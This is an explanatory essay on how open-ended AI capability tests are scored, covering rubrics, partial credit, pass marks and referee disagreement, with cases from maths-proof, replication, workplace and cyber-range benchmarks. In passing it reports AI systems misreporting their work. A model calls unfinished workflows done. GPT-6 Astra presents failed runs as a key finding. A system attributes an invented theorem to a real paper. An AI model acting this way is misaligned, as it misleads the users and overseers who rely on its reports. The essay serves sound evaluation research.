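# Grading Open-Ended Expert Tasks in AI Capability Assessment

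## What has to be decided before an open-ended answer gets a score?

Capability assessment means testing what an AI model can do. Developers do it before they release a model, and academic groups and independent testers do it too. Many of the best-known tests use questions with an answer key. The model picks an option or gives a number, a program compares that with the stored answer, and the score is the share of matches. People can disagree about whether a question was worth asking, but once the key exists, the grading leaves little room for dispute.

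Expert tasks rarely come with an answer key. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on two kinds of science problem. The olympiad track has problems with a single right number, expression or short phrase. The research track has pieces of research that would take a PhD scientist at least three to five hours, and a grader awards each answer up to ten points. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored 77% on the olympiad track and 25% on the research track. Some of that gap surely reflects a difference in difficulty, but the 25% is the share of research answers that earned at least seven points, and a threshold of six or eight could have produced quite a different number from the same answers.

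An open-ended task is a task whose acceptable answers can't all be listed in advance, so a grader has to judge each output. An output is whatever the model submits, such as an answer, a proof, a protocol, a program or a report.

A mathematical proof can be correct even if it takes a route that nobody foresaw. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from June 2026 in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. One system settled a question about randomly disturbed heat flow with an argument that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. Computers can do part of the checking when a proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a machine verify it and return a yes or no. Even then, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the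 open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out in its coverage of an OpenAI announcement. Many proofs also come without such a check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

A laboratory protocol, the written instructions for an experiment, is harder to check because carrying it out may take weeks. If the organism is dangerous, nobody will carry it out just to grade a model. The grader therefore usually reads the text and predicts what would happen. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not intend. The grader can run it, but someone still has to decide whether a crash is enough or whether the attacker must gain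 control, and whether working once in ten tries counts. Research replication is hard to grade because there is so much to check. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked models to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and found that a human expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt.

### From output to published number

Turning an output into a published percentage requires seven decisions. Different people make them, sometimes months before the test and sometimes after it.

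Someone has to decide what the grader sees, and the test's designer normally does this before any model runs. A grader of proofs may get only the problem and the output, or may also get a reference answer, the task author's own solution, for comparison. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) prints instructions for a language-model grader, an AI model that scores another model's outputs. This grader gets the problem, a reference answer, the grading guidelines and the proof, and one version of the instructions includes the warning that the reference is "not necessarily the only valid solution". A grader who forgets that will produce false fails, which are good outputs that get a bad grade, in this case because they look unfamiliar. Without a reference, the bigger worry is probably the false pass, a bad output that gets a good grade because it reads well. The designer can also withhold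 information on purpose. First Proof's editors gave the AI systems random animal names so that referees could not know which system's proof they were grading.

Evaluators must also decide which features of the output count. They usually use a rubric, a written list of what an output must contain or achieve, with the points each item earns. Experts in the subject tend to write it along with the task. For PaperBench, this took several weeks per paper, with help from one of the paper's original authors, and the models under test never saw the rubric. Anything the experts leave out has no effect on the score, even if a professional would consider it important. In the third batch of First Proof (2026), in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten proofs right, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate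 citations. If a success had required both, the model could have scored at most four. An internal OpenAI biology test, quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, similarly measures the accuracy of a model's new method and grades its novelty separately.

How to judge each item is the decision that leaves the most room for discretion and is least visible to outsiders. Designers can write down a standard beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model) has a four-level scale for whether a plan is feasible, from 0, for fundamental errors across several steps, to 3, for a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes. The individual grader still has to decide what "significant" means for a given output. Written standards also differ. *One-Sided Verification Under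 Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two policies for grading proofs. Suppose a proof states a hard intermediate result, sketches a sensible way to prove it, and moves on. The gap is substantial under the policy for olympiad solutions, but minor under the policy for research-level proofs unless someone has found a reason why the sketched approach fails.

The verdicts on single items then have to become one score. Here the designer chooses whether to give partial credit, meaning points for an output that is right in some respects but not in all. PaperBench takes a weighted average of thousands of pass-or-fail items. *PACE* (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, adds and subtracts when it grades proofs of known theorems:

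Q = max{0, Σa − Σd}

Each *a* is the credit for one checkpoint in the argument, and each *d* is a deduction for a further gap. A proof with credits of 0.8 and one gap with a deduction of 0.3 scores 0.5. In this scheme, a hopeless proof gets zero, the same as a blank page. First Proof went further in October and gave wrong answers negative scores, so a system would score higher by submitting nothing. A designer can also declare certain mistakes critical failures, which make the whole output fail however good the rest is.

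A pass mark is the score or rating at which an output counts as a success. Wang and colleagues set theirs at seven points out of ten and had the problem writers calibrate the questions to it in advance. Under that rule, a model that earned 6.5 points on every question would average 65% but have a success rate of zero. The pass mark is the easiest of these choices to revisit late, since anyone who has the scores can recompute the result in a minute. A post-hoc grading decision is a choice about scoring that someone makes after seeing the outputs, and it can involve more than the pass mark. In First Proof's second batch, some referees asked the editors where the boundaries between the four ratings lay, so they learned at least part of the standard while they were grading.

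Graders also disagree. Inter-rater agreement measures how often independent graders give the same output the same verdict, and adjudication turns conflicting grades into one. Test organizers may choose the adjudication procedure in advance. At First Proof, two or three referees read each proof and an editorial board issued the verdict. Under the rule described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), when a case goes to a second round, every AI judge on the panel grades again after seeing the first assessments, and the lowest new score stands. That guards well against false passes but produces more false fails. Another option is to discard disputed cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses First Proof's 39 graded proofs to test automatic checkers. It excludes one error-prone system and keeps only proofs on which the referees agreed, which leaves 16, 13 of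 them flawed. This is a sensible way to get trustworthy labels for testing a checker, but it would be useless for measuring how good the systems were, because it removes the borderline proofs.

Finally, whoever writes up the results has to decide how to turn scores on single tasks into a headline result. Starace and colleagues average over 20 papers, and they gave a zero to the 10 of 646 runs in which a model had used forbidden sources. Wang and colleagues average the research track over 30 independent trials. First Proof's second batch allowed one attempt per problem, and across four systems seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this is not a 70% score for any one system, since it pools the best of all four. Howlett (2026) credited the best single model with "six or seven" of the ten, in an article whose headline gave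 the result as a school grade, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

### Nine sound steps and one fatal error

The same answer can get very different scores depending on these decisions. In a hypothetical case, a model writes a ten-step protocol for purifying a harmless enzyme. Nine steps are sound, but in step seven the model gives the overnight storage temperature as 70 °C instead of 4 °C, which would destroy the enzyme.

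A grader whose rubric gives one point per step awards the protocol nine out of ten, which passes comfortably if the pass mark is 70%. The score fairly describes how much of the procedure the model got right, and it would be useful for tracking progress from one model to the next. But it is a poor guide to whether anyone would end up with an enzyme, because a protocol whose only fault was a forgotten label on a tube would also get 90%.

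Another grader treats any error that ruins the result as a critical failure and fails the whole protocol. This correctly reflects what would happen if a beginner or a robot followed the text to the letter, but it gives the protocol the same grade as a page of nonsense. If a developer's next three models cut the number of fatal errors from six to three to one, the score stays at zero until the last error is gone, so anyone watching only the pass rate would miss the earlier progress.

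A working biochemist might pass it, because anyone who has handled enzymes would see the 70, assume it was a slip, and put the sample in the fridge. That passing grade is for the model together with a competent reader, and it depends on a guess about who that reader is. There is some evidence that the guess matters. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, and those who didn't know how carried them forward. The grade also doesn't show how much the model contributed, since a biochemist able to fix step seven may have been able to write the other nine steps.

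If the model makes one such slip in each of 20 protocols, the published result is 90%, 0% or 100%, depending on the grader, even though the outputs are identical. None of the three graders has made a mistake, but each has answered a different question, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which. Publishing more than one figure helps. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports both critical failures and fractional scores for a trial of virology protocols. Participants with that model's help averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6, while mean fractional scores ran from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent.

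### Scores and safety thresholds

Developers compare scores like these with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Part of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 came from two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Slightly harsher grading of one or two items could have lowered the 0.81 to below 0.80. That would probably have changed little, because Anthropic already treated earlier models as having reached this capability threshold. Anthropic also acknowledges that the automatic scoring in another of its biology tests may reject valid approaches and pass designs that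 would not work. For the higher threshold, on novel weapons, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of the determination depends on exercises in which people probe the model and judge what it produces. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

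## How much does the score depend on credit for partial work?

Once a grader has marked every item in a rubric, evaluators usually combine the marks into a score in one of three ways. A weighted average gives credit for whatever is right. All-or-nothing scoring counts an output as a success only if every item passes. An average with an override is an ordinary average unless the grader finds a critical failure, which sets the score to zero. The choice of rule can determine whether a series of models appears to improve slowly or all at once.

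### Averaging

PaperBench, the test of reproducing machine-learning papers, takes the weighted average to great lengths. Starace and colleagues split each paper's contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The requirements form a tree. At the tips are the leaves, single requirements that either pass (1) or fail (0). Every requirement higher up gets its score from the ones directly below it, which are its children:

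S(parent) = Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the score of child *i* and wᵢ is the weight the rubric's writers gave it. The calculation starts at the leaves and works up to the root, whose score is the result for the whole paper.

Some leaves are about whether the code looks correct, some about whether it ran on a fresh machine, and some about whether it produced the paper's results. Take an invented paper with a main finding (weight 2) and a minor finding (weight 1). Under each finding there is a leaf for the code (weight 1), one for running it (weight 1) and one for matching the published result (weight 2). A model writes good code for both findings, gets only the main experiment to run, and matches neither result. Its scores are:

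- Main finding: (1×1 + 1×1 + 2×0) / 4 = 0.50
- Minor finding: (1×1 + 1×0 + 2×0) / 4 = 0.25
- Whole paper: (2×0.50 + 1×0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.42

The model scores 42% even though it reproduced none of the results. If the rubric's writers had given matching the results a weight of 6 instead of 2, the same marks would have come to 21%. The weights also make some leaves count for far more than others. With the original weight of 2, matching the main result alone would have raised the score from 42% to 75%.

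Starace and colleagues deliberately gave credit for incomplete work. They point out that a rubric could consist only of leaves for matching results, since that is what replication means, but they added leaves for writing and running code so that scores would rise gradually as models improved. They weighted each part by its importance to the paper, which may have little to do with its difficulty. A model can therefore earn a good share of its points from the parts that are easy for it.

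Partial credit made it possible to rank the participants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original 2025 test, averaged 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, and people with or working towards machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. If a replication had counted only when every leaf passed, everyone, including the humans, would very likely have scored zero.

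Points for early steps don't predict points for later ones very well. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades only the rubric items for writing code, and o1 scored 43.4% on it. Scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Starace and colleagues recommend the cheaper version only as a noisy first indication.

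### All or nothing

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps went. Its average credit is *p*, but its chance of getting all 20 steps right is only *p*²⁰. The third column below is for a rubric that treats three of the steps as critical and gives the output zero if any of them goes wrong.

| Reliability of each step | Average credit | Average with three critical steps | All 20 steps right |
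|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 67% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, average credit rises by only nine points, but the model's mistakes fall from two per attempt to one every five attempts, and its chance of a flawless attempt rises from about one in eight to four in five. Anyone who wants to use the output without checking it will care much more about the last column.

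The rule behind the third column is

Score = C × A

where *A* is the ordinary average and *C* is 1 if every critical step is right and 0 otherwise. A designer who marks no step as critical gets the plain average back, and one who marks all 20 gets all-or-nothing scoring. So the number of critical items matters a great deal, and each one needs a reason. PaperBench has a mild version of such an override. A submission without the script that reruns the experiments gets zero on every leaf about running code or matching results, however good the code is, but it keeps its points for the code.

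The table assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they often cluster. A model that misunderstands the task may get all 20 steps wrong. With average credit of 90%, the share of flawless attempts could be anything from zero (if every attempt has two mistakes) to 90% (if nine attempts are perfect for every one that is entirely wrong). Calculating either figure from the other requires the results of the individual attempts.

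Some test designers publish both an all-or-nothing score and a partial-credit score but use only one as the headline result. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models on office workflows that run across several apps. A model gets credit for a task in the headline score only if every check passes, and the fraction of checks passed is published for debugging and training. A decent argument for this strictness is that someone who receives nine tenths of a workflow and a message saying it is finished may be worse off than someone who receives nothing, because they won't look for the missing tenth. A plain average would still give that output 90%. In one analysis that Zapier cites, Anthropic's Opus had reported the job as done in 72% of its failures, and Google's Gemini had done so in 91% of its failures.

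### Why progress can look sudden

Researchers disagreed in 2023 about the kind of steep rise shown in the table's last column. Language models had seemed to acquire some abilities abruptly as they grew. Small and medium-sized models scored close to zero on a task, and then a larger one did well. The researchers who noticed this pattern called these emergent abilities, and they worried people who hoped to anticipate dangerous capabilities.

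Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric caused much of the apparent suddenness with which abilities emerge as models improve. In one of their examples, models did arithmetic and got credit only if the whole answer was right. If a model gets each token (a small piece of text) right with probability *p*, its chance of getting an answer of *L* tokens right is roughly *p* to the power *L*. As *p* rises steadily, the score for a long answer therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the answers of GPT-3 models by how many corrections they needed, performance improved fairly smoothly. Testing on more questions also showed that even the small models did slightly better than chance.

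"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two metrics, both of them harsh. It then produced similar jumps in image-processing networks, which nobody had credited with emergent abilities, by choosing a harsh metric.

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that popularized the term "emergent abilities", replied that people often care about the harsh metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than 5, but it is hard to say how much credit it deserves, or why it should get any. In another reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On some tests, performance stayed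 at the level of guessing until prediction reached a certain quality and then rose, even with smoother metrics.

Harsh metrics seem to explain many of the jumps but not all of them. Wei's point is compatible with Schaeffer's. If a task has value only when all of it is right, that value really can increase suddenly, even though the underlying skills grew slowly. So for forecasters, repeated scores of zero under all-or-nothing scoring are weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

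### Pass marks on a points scale

A pass mark is a compromise between partial credit and all-or-nothing grading, because the grader gives points for partial work and then converts the total into a pass or a fail. FrontierScience sets the pass mark for a research answer at seven points out of ten. Wang and colleagues give points for intermediate reasoning as well as for the conclusion, and in one of their sample rubrics the grader can also award half points. That rubric is for a question about making phthalocyanines, a family of pigments. An answer gets a full point for explaining that the traditional method forms all the links in the molecule at once, which leaves chemists little control over particular positions. It gets half a point for mentioning the method's limitations without that explanation.

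An answer can therefore lose up to three points anywhere and still pass. It can even get the final conclusion wrong, if that is worth three points or less. That may be reasonable for a test of scientific reasoning, but it would be odd to describe the pass rate as the share of research problems the model solved.

The pass mark also hides how the points are spread across questions. A model that earns 6.5 points on every question never passes, while one that earns ten on half the questions and three on the rest has the same average but a 50% success rate. The averages alone don't show this difference, and the success rates alone make the first model look useless. Yet half a point more on each question would raise the first model's success rate from 0% to 100% and leave the second's at 50%.

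Which of the two is better depends on the user. A scientist who can tell a ten-point answer from a three-point one would probably prefer the second, since half its answers are complete, but one who can't might be safer with the first, whose faults are predictable. Wang and colleagues note that the same rubrics could also yield average points, or success rates at other pass marks. Publishing how many answers earned each number of points would let readers calculate all of these.

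Credit for partial work also affects the score when graders give one overall rating instead of adding up items. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study that rated AI's work on a scale up to 9. In late 2025, models reached a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks. The probability of reaching a 9, which meant superior work, never exceeded 50% at any task length.

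### Good grades for work that nobody would accept

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, and the results show how widely average credit and usable work can differ. It started with a strict standard. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do tasks from his own job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents failed every one. An employer can draw a clear conclusion from that result, but it gives researchers little to measure the next model against.

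Epoch then built a larger test with rubrics. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round from October 2026. Six models each got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The score was the share of rubric items that the output met. The rubric items were those on which Epoch would judge an employee, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

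Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues nevertheless say that Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also warn against reading 65% as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned their points on the easier items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

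In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Under an averaged score, a report like that could still earn points for running the experiment, analyzing the data and writing it up clearly, even though it would leave readers believing something false.

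The next round, in November, used newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Human graders gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average grade of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. When analyzing a data center, two Claude models did meet the standard Epoch would set for a contractor, so even the number of models that pass depends on which standard is applied.

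By the strict standard, both rounds ended in the same result and all the models were equally unfit. With partial credit, the average scores separate two models that roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores. If the two rounds are comparable, the averages also suggest that Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's gained none. These differences matter for forecasting, but an employer deciding whether to replace someone can ignore them.

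The zero also needs careful interpretation, because in October Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test hard, but if testers retire tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look further from usable work than they are. FrontierScience has a related bias, since its designers discarded or rewrote draft research questions on which OpenAI's own models scored highly.

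Partial credit is easier to interpret when it measures the outcome people want and no one has to choose weights. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a machine-learning technique and compared its improvement with that of a method human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. That 15% is a share of a measured performance gain, whereas Epoch's 65% is a share of rubric items. It still doesn't measure how useful the result is, because a company that already has the human method may have no use for a weaker one.

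### Counting steps in a cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends with the attacker in control of the whole network. Testers can report the average number of steps completed, which gives partial credit, or the share of attempts that complete all 32.

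For a long time, only the average number of steps completed rose. The blog monkfrom.earth gives approximate averages from the institute's chart: about three steps for GPT-4o, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and just over 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. None of these models finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview then averaged about 22 steps, and in April 2026 it finished the attack in three of ten attempts. By May, according to Tech Jack Solutions, Mythos was finishing it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos also became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in about three of ten attempts.

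The rate of completed attacks stayed at zero, then jumped to 60% within two months. The average score with partial credit had already risen more than fivefold before any model completed an attack. For a safety team that needs time to prepare defenses, this early warning is probably the best argument for partial credit.

The average number of steps was a poor guide to when a model would first complete the attack, though. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the attack slightly more than one time in five. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed it. Perhaps its attempts ran out of computing budget, but a few steps were also likely much harder than the others. Mythos Preview was the only model on the chart to get past several milestones in the middle of the attack. A model can complete many more of the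 steps before a hard one without getting any better at the hard one.

The average for Mythos Preview also describes few of its attempts well. If the 22 steps and the three completions come from the same ten attempts, the seven that failed averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average, and most of the difference between the two models came from the three completed attempts.

How much an unfinished attack matters depends on who is using the model. A skilled human could take over where the model gets stuck, and an intruder who never controls the whole network may still steal something valuable. For an unskilled attacker, completing 22 steps may be no more useful than completing three. Data on how many attempts got past each milestone would show where models stop and what kind of help would get them further.

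## How good does an answer have to be to count as correct?

Before adding up points or counting completed steps, someone has to decide how many faults an answer can have and still count as correct. This choice is separate from the scoring rule. A grader can forgive a slip that any reader would correct even under all-or-nothing scoring, or refuse the point for an item unless every detail is right even when the final score is an average over many items. Designers make the same choice when they tell a language-model grader to be strict or lenient.

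First Proof's second batch, from June 2026, is a good case for studying how the passing standard affects the score. The editors published a verdict and their reasons for every solution, so anyone can recount the passes under a stricter or looser standard.

### Four ratings and two rules

Four systems tried the ten problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and often have them check the work. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without a solution to one problem. About 30 expert referees then met at Harvard for two days and graded the anonymized solutions.

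Abouzaid and colleagues announced the four ratings before the meeting. A solution was essentially flawless if the only disagreements were about style. It needed minor revisions if it had a few errors that were easy to correct, and major revisions if a flaw in carrying out the strategy would take significant work to fix. Referees rejected a solution if its strategy was not clearly salvageable. The top two ratings counted as solving the problem.

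The pass line therefore ran between minor and major revisions. The editors told referees who were unsure how to classify an error or gap in a proof to imagine a mathematician who knew the field repairing it. The revisions were minor if the referee was so confident in this person that nobody would need to review the correction, and major otherwise. This rule depends on how hard the repair is, which can have little to do with how large the error looks. A wrong formula that affects three pages needs only minor revisions if everyone in the field knows the right one, but even a single unproved sentence is a major problem when nobody is sure how to prove it. The verdict also depends on the referee, since a specialist who sees the fix at once will be more confident than a colleague who doesn't.

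The editors also told referees not to rate a comprehensible and mathematically correct proof lower than minor revisions, "however bad the exposition or citations". UCLA's solution to a topology problem may have passed because of this rule. The referees agreed that it was correct but unfit for publication. It was far too long, and it used "admissible" throughout without defining it.

Howlett compared First Proof's pass line to the "accept with minor revisions" of mathematics journals, but a journal would have been stricter about credit. Three of the solutions to problem 2, on the geometry of paper Möbius bands, followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil's solution copied his paper line by line in places, including the labels, and never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author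 who did that, but all three solutions passed. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that all the systems were instructed to cite their sources fully.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) counts a proof as correct only if it contains all the necessary steps, except those that follow simply from standard methods. It grades a proof with a non-central gap as "partial", whereas First Proof would have passed the same proof if an expert could close the gap without supervision.

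### The same proofs counted three ways

The published verdicts on the 39 solutions give the following numbers of solved problems, depending on the lowest rating that counts as a pass.

| System | Flawless only | Minor revisions or better | Major revisions or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
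| Solved by at least one system | 3 | 7 | 9 |

For the same outputs and referee reports, the combined result is three, seven or nine problems out of ten, depending on how good an answer has to be to count as correct. The pass rate per solution is 13%, 44% or 51%.

The standard for a correct answer also affects how systems compare. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 to run and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117. ProofCouncil solved one more problem if proofs needing minor revisions pass, but no more if only flawless proofs do. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, ranked UCLA's harness second and OpenAI's model third. Under the official pass line they tie at five each, and OpenAI's model is ahead if only flawless proofs count.

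The drop from nine to seven and the drop from seven to three have different causes. The first removes Problems 8 and 10, which need major revisions to pass because their proofs had real gaps. The second removes Problems 1, 2, 3 and 9, which fail if only flawless proofs count. For each of these four, the editors describe at least one solution as correct or free of technical errors, and the complaints are mostly about missing credit or confusing writing. The figure of three is therefore of little use for judging whether AI systems can find valid arguments, and better measures whether they can write a paper.

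The top rating isn't a very good measure of whether a solution's references are sound either. If a solution had to pass and have no reference problems flagged by the referees, at most three problems would remain, but not the same three. Problem 5, on randomly disturbed heat flow, would drop out because ProofCouncil's solution lacked a citation, although all three referees had rated it essentially flawless. Problem 1 would come back in because the referees found nothing wrong with the references in ProofCouncil's solution, which had missed the top rating for confusing wording.

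### Three proofs near the line

Referees were split between major revisions and rejection on ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, which concerns matroids (structures that generalize independence in algebra). A crucial step relied on a supposedly known fact, but one of the two works cited for it proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but they agreed that finding one would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution. A more generous verdict would have raised ProofCouncil's total in the last column from seven to eight, but it would not have changed the combined count, because UCLA's solution to the same problem got major revisions.

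For problem 10, on algebras of operators, all three referees asked for major revisions to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution. One thought the approach worked but placed the solution between major revisions and rejection, because it didn't prove the main technical result and cited a paper without explaining how to apply it. ProofCouncil's solution also got major revisions, and one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it. The problem's author had estimated that a strong graduate student in the field would need two or three weeks to work out and write up the whole proof. A solution that failed the test could therefore still have saved time, at least for an expert.

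Problem 3 raises the separate question of how much of a problem an answer has to cover. It concerns a weighted sum of coin flips, each with probability *p* of heads, where the weights add up to 1 and the sum therefore averages *p*. The task was to find the values of *p* for which the chance that the sum reaches its average is at least *p*, whatever the weights. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved this inequality only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that extending the proof to all values up to 1/3 would be very hard. ProofCouncil showed that the inequality can fail for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for fractions such as 1/4 and 2/7, including a family of cases that appears to be new. All three referees asked for minor revisions, so the problem counted as solved.

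If the editors had required a complete answer, problem 3 would not have been on the list of seven, and the human solution would have failed too. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later attempt on the same ten problems by a harness called Ansatz. It reports ten passes out of ten but marks the one on problem 3 as partial. The "10/10" score alone doesn't show that the question is still partly open.

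### Separate scores and negative marks

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so mathematics and scholarship no longer shared a scale. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or higher. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. A harness called MerLean got four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, none.

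A citation requirement would cut GPT-6 Astra's score to at most four, and possibly to one. ProofCouncil's score would fall less, from nine to six or seven, because the referees judged the citations adequate in seven of its solutions, and at least six of those must be among its nine correct proofs. The two systems are two problems apart on correctness alone, but a citation requirement could widen the gap to as many as six.

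Whether a citation error should count against an answer depends on the error. When a system uses Schwartz's method without naming him, the omission harms Schwartz and readers who want to know where the idea came from, but the proof is still valid. A false citation, however, can hide a missing step. On problem 4 in the second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such statement. On problem 5, it cited a real result but overstated its conclusion. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble spotting that error. Even a grader who looks only at correctness has to check references like these, because the proof depends on them.

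The negative marks for wrong answers address another weakness of the earlier scale, which put very different work under the same label. In June the editors rejected 19 solutions. One was ProofCouncil's solution to problem 4, which made some progress beyond the existing literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. It got the same rating as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's invented theorem, though someone who has to act on the answer would much prefer a solution that admits its failure.

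If a solution could only be entirely right (1) or entirely wrong (−1), a system with probability *p* of being right would expect a score of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

from submitting. It would therefore do better to stay silent whenever its chance of being right was below one half. But this incentive exists only if people look at the average score. The headline result was the number of correct solutions, and a wrong answer does no more damage to that number than a blank page.

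Siege declined five problems, scored zero on each of them, and got three of the other five right. It therefore solved three problems to GPT-6 Astra's seven. The gap is much smaller when only submitted answers are counted, with 60% of Siege's correct and 70% of GPT-6 Astra's. The number of problems solved is a better measure of what a system can do, while the share of submitted answers that are correct helps a user judge how far to trust the answers it submits.

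The new scale also makes it harder to compare the two batches. First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June, which implies that ProofCouncil scored seven in June. In the published verdicts it scored six, and it reaches seven only if it gets credit for the problem it lost to technical errors. The editors considered it plausible that it would have earned a flawless rating on that problem. The problems were also new, and their human proofs ran to as many as 12 pages instead of eight. Any of these changes could account for part of the measured improvement, although a rise to nine out of ten is hard to explain without better systems.

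*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that Ansatz solved nine of the third batch's problems, the same number as ProofCouncil. A language model graded Ansatz by comparing its conclusions with the published answers and the referees' summaries, but did not review the proofs. By contrast, human referees accepted ProofCouncil's nine proofs. Mathematicians would normally consider acceptance by referees the harder standard, since an argument with a gap can still reach a true conclusion.

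### Code that passes the tests

A grader can run code to see whether it works, but that doesn't settle what standard the code should meet. Many coding benchmarks take a real request from an open-source project, ask a model to write the change, and run tests that the project's developers wrote. These tests can have faults, and even a sound test checks only whether the program behaves correctly. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether other people can read and maintain the code.

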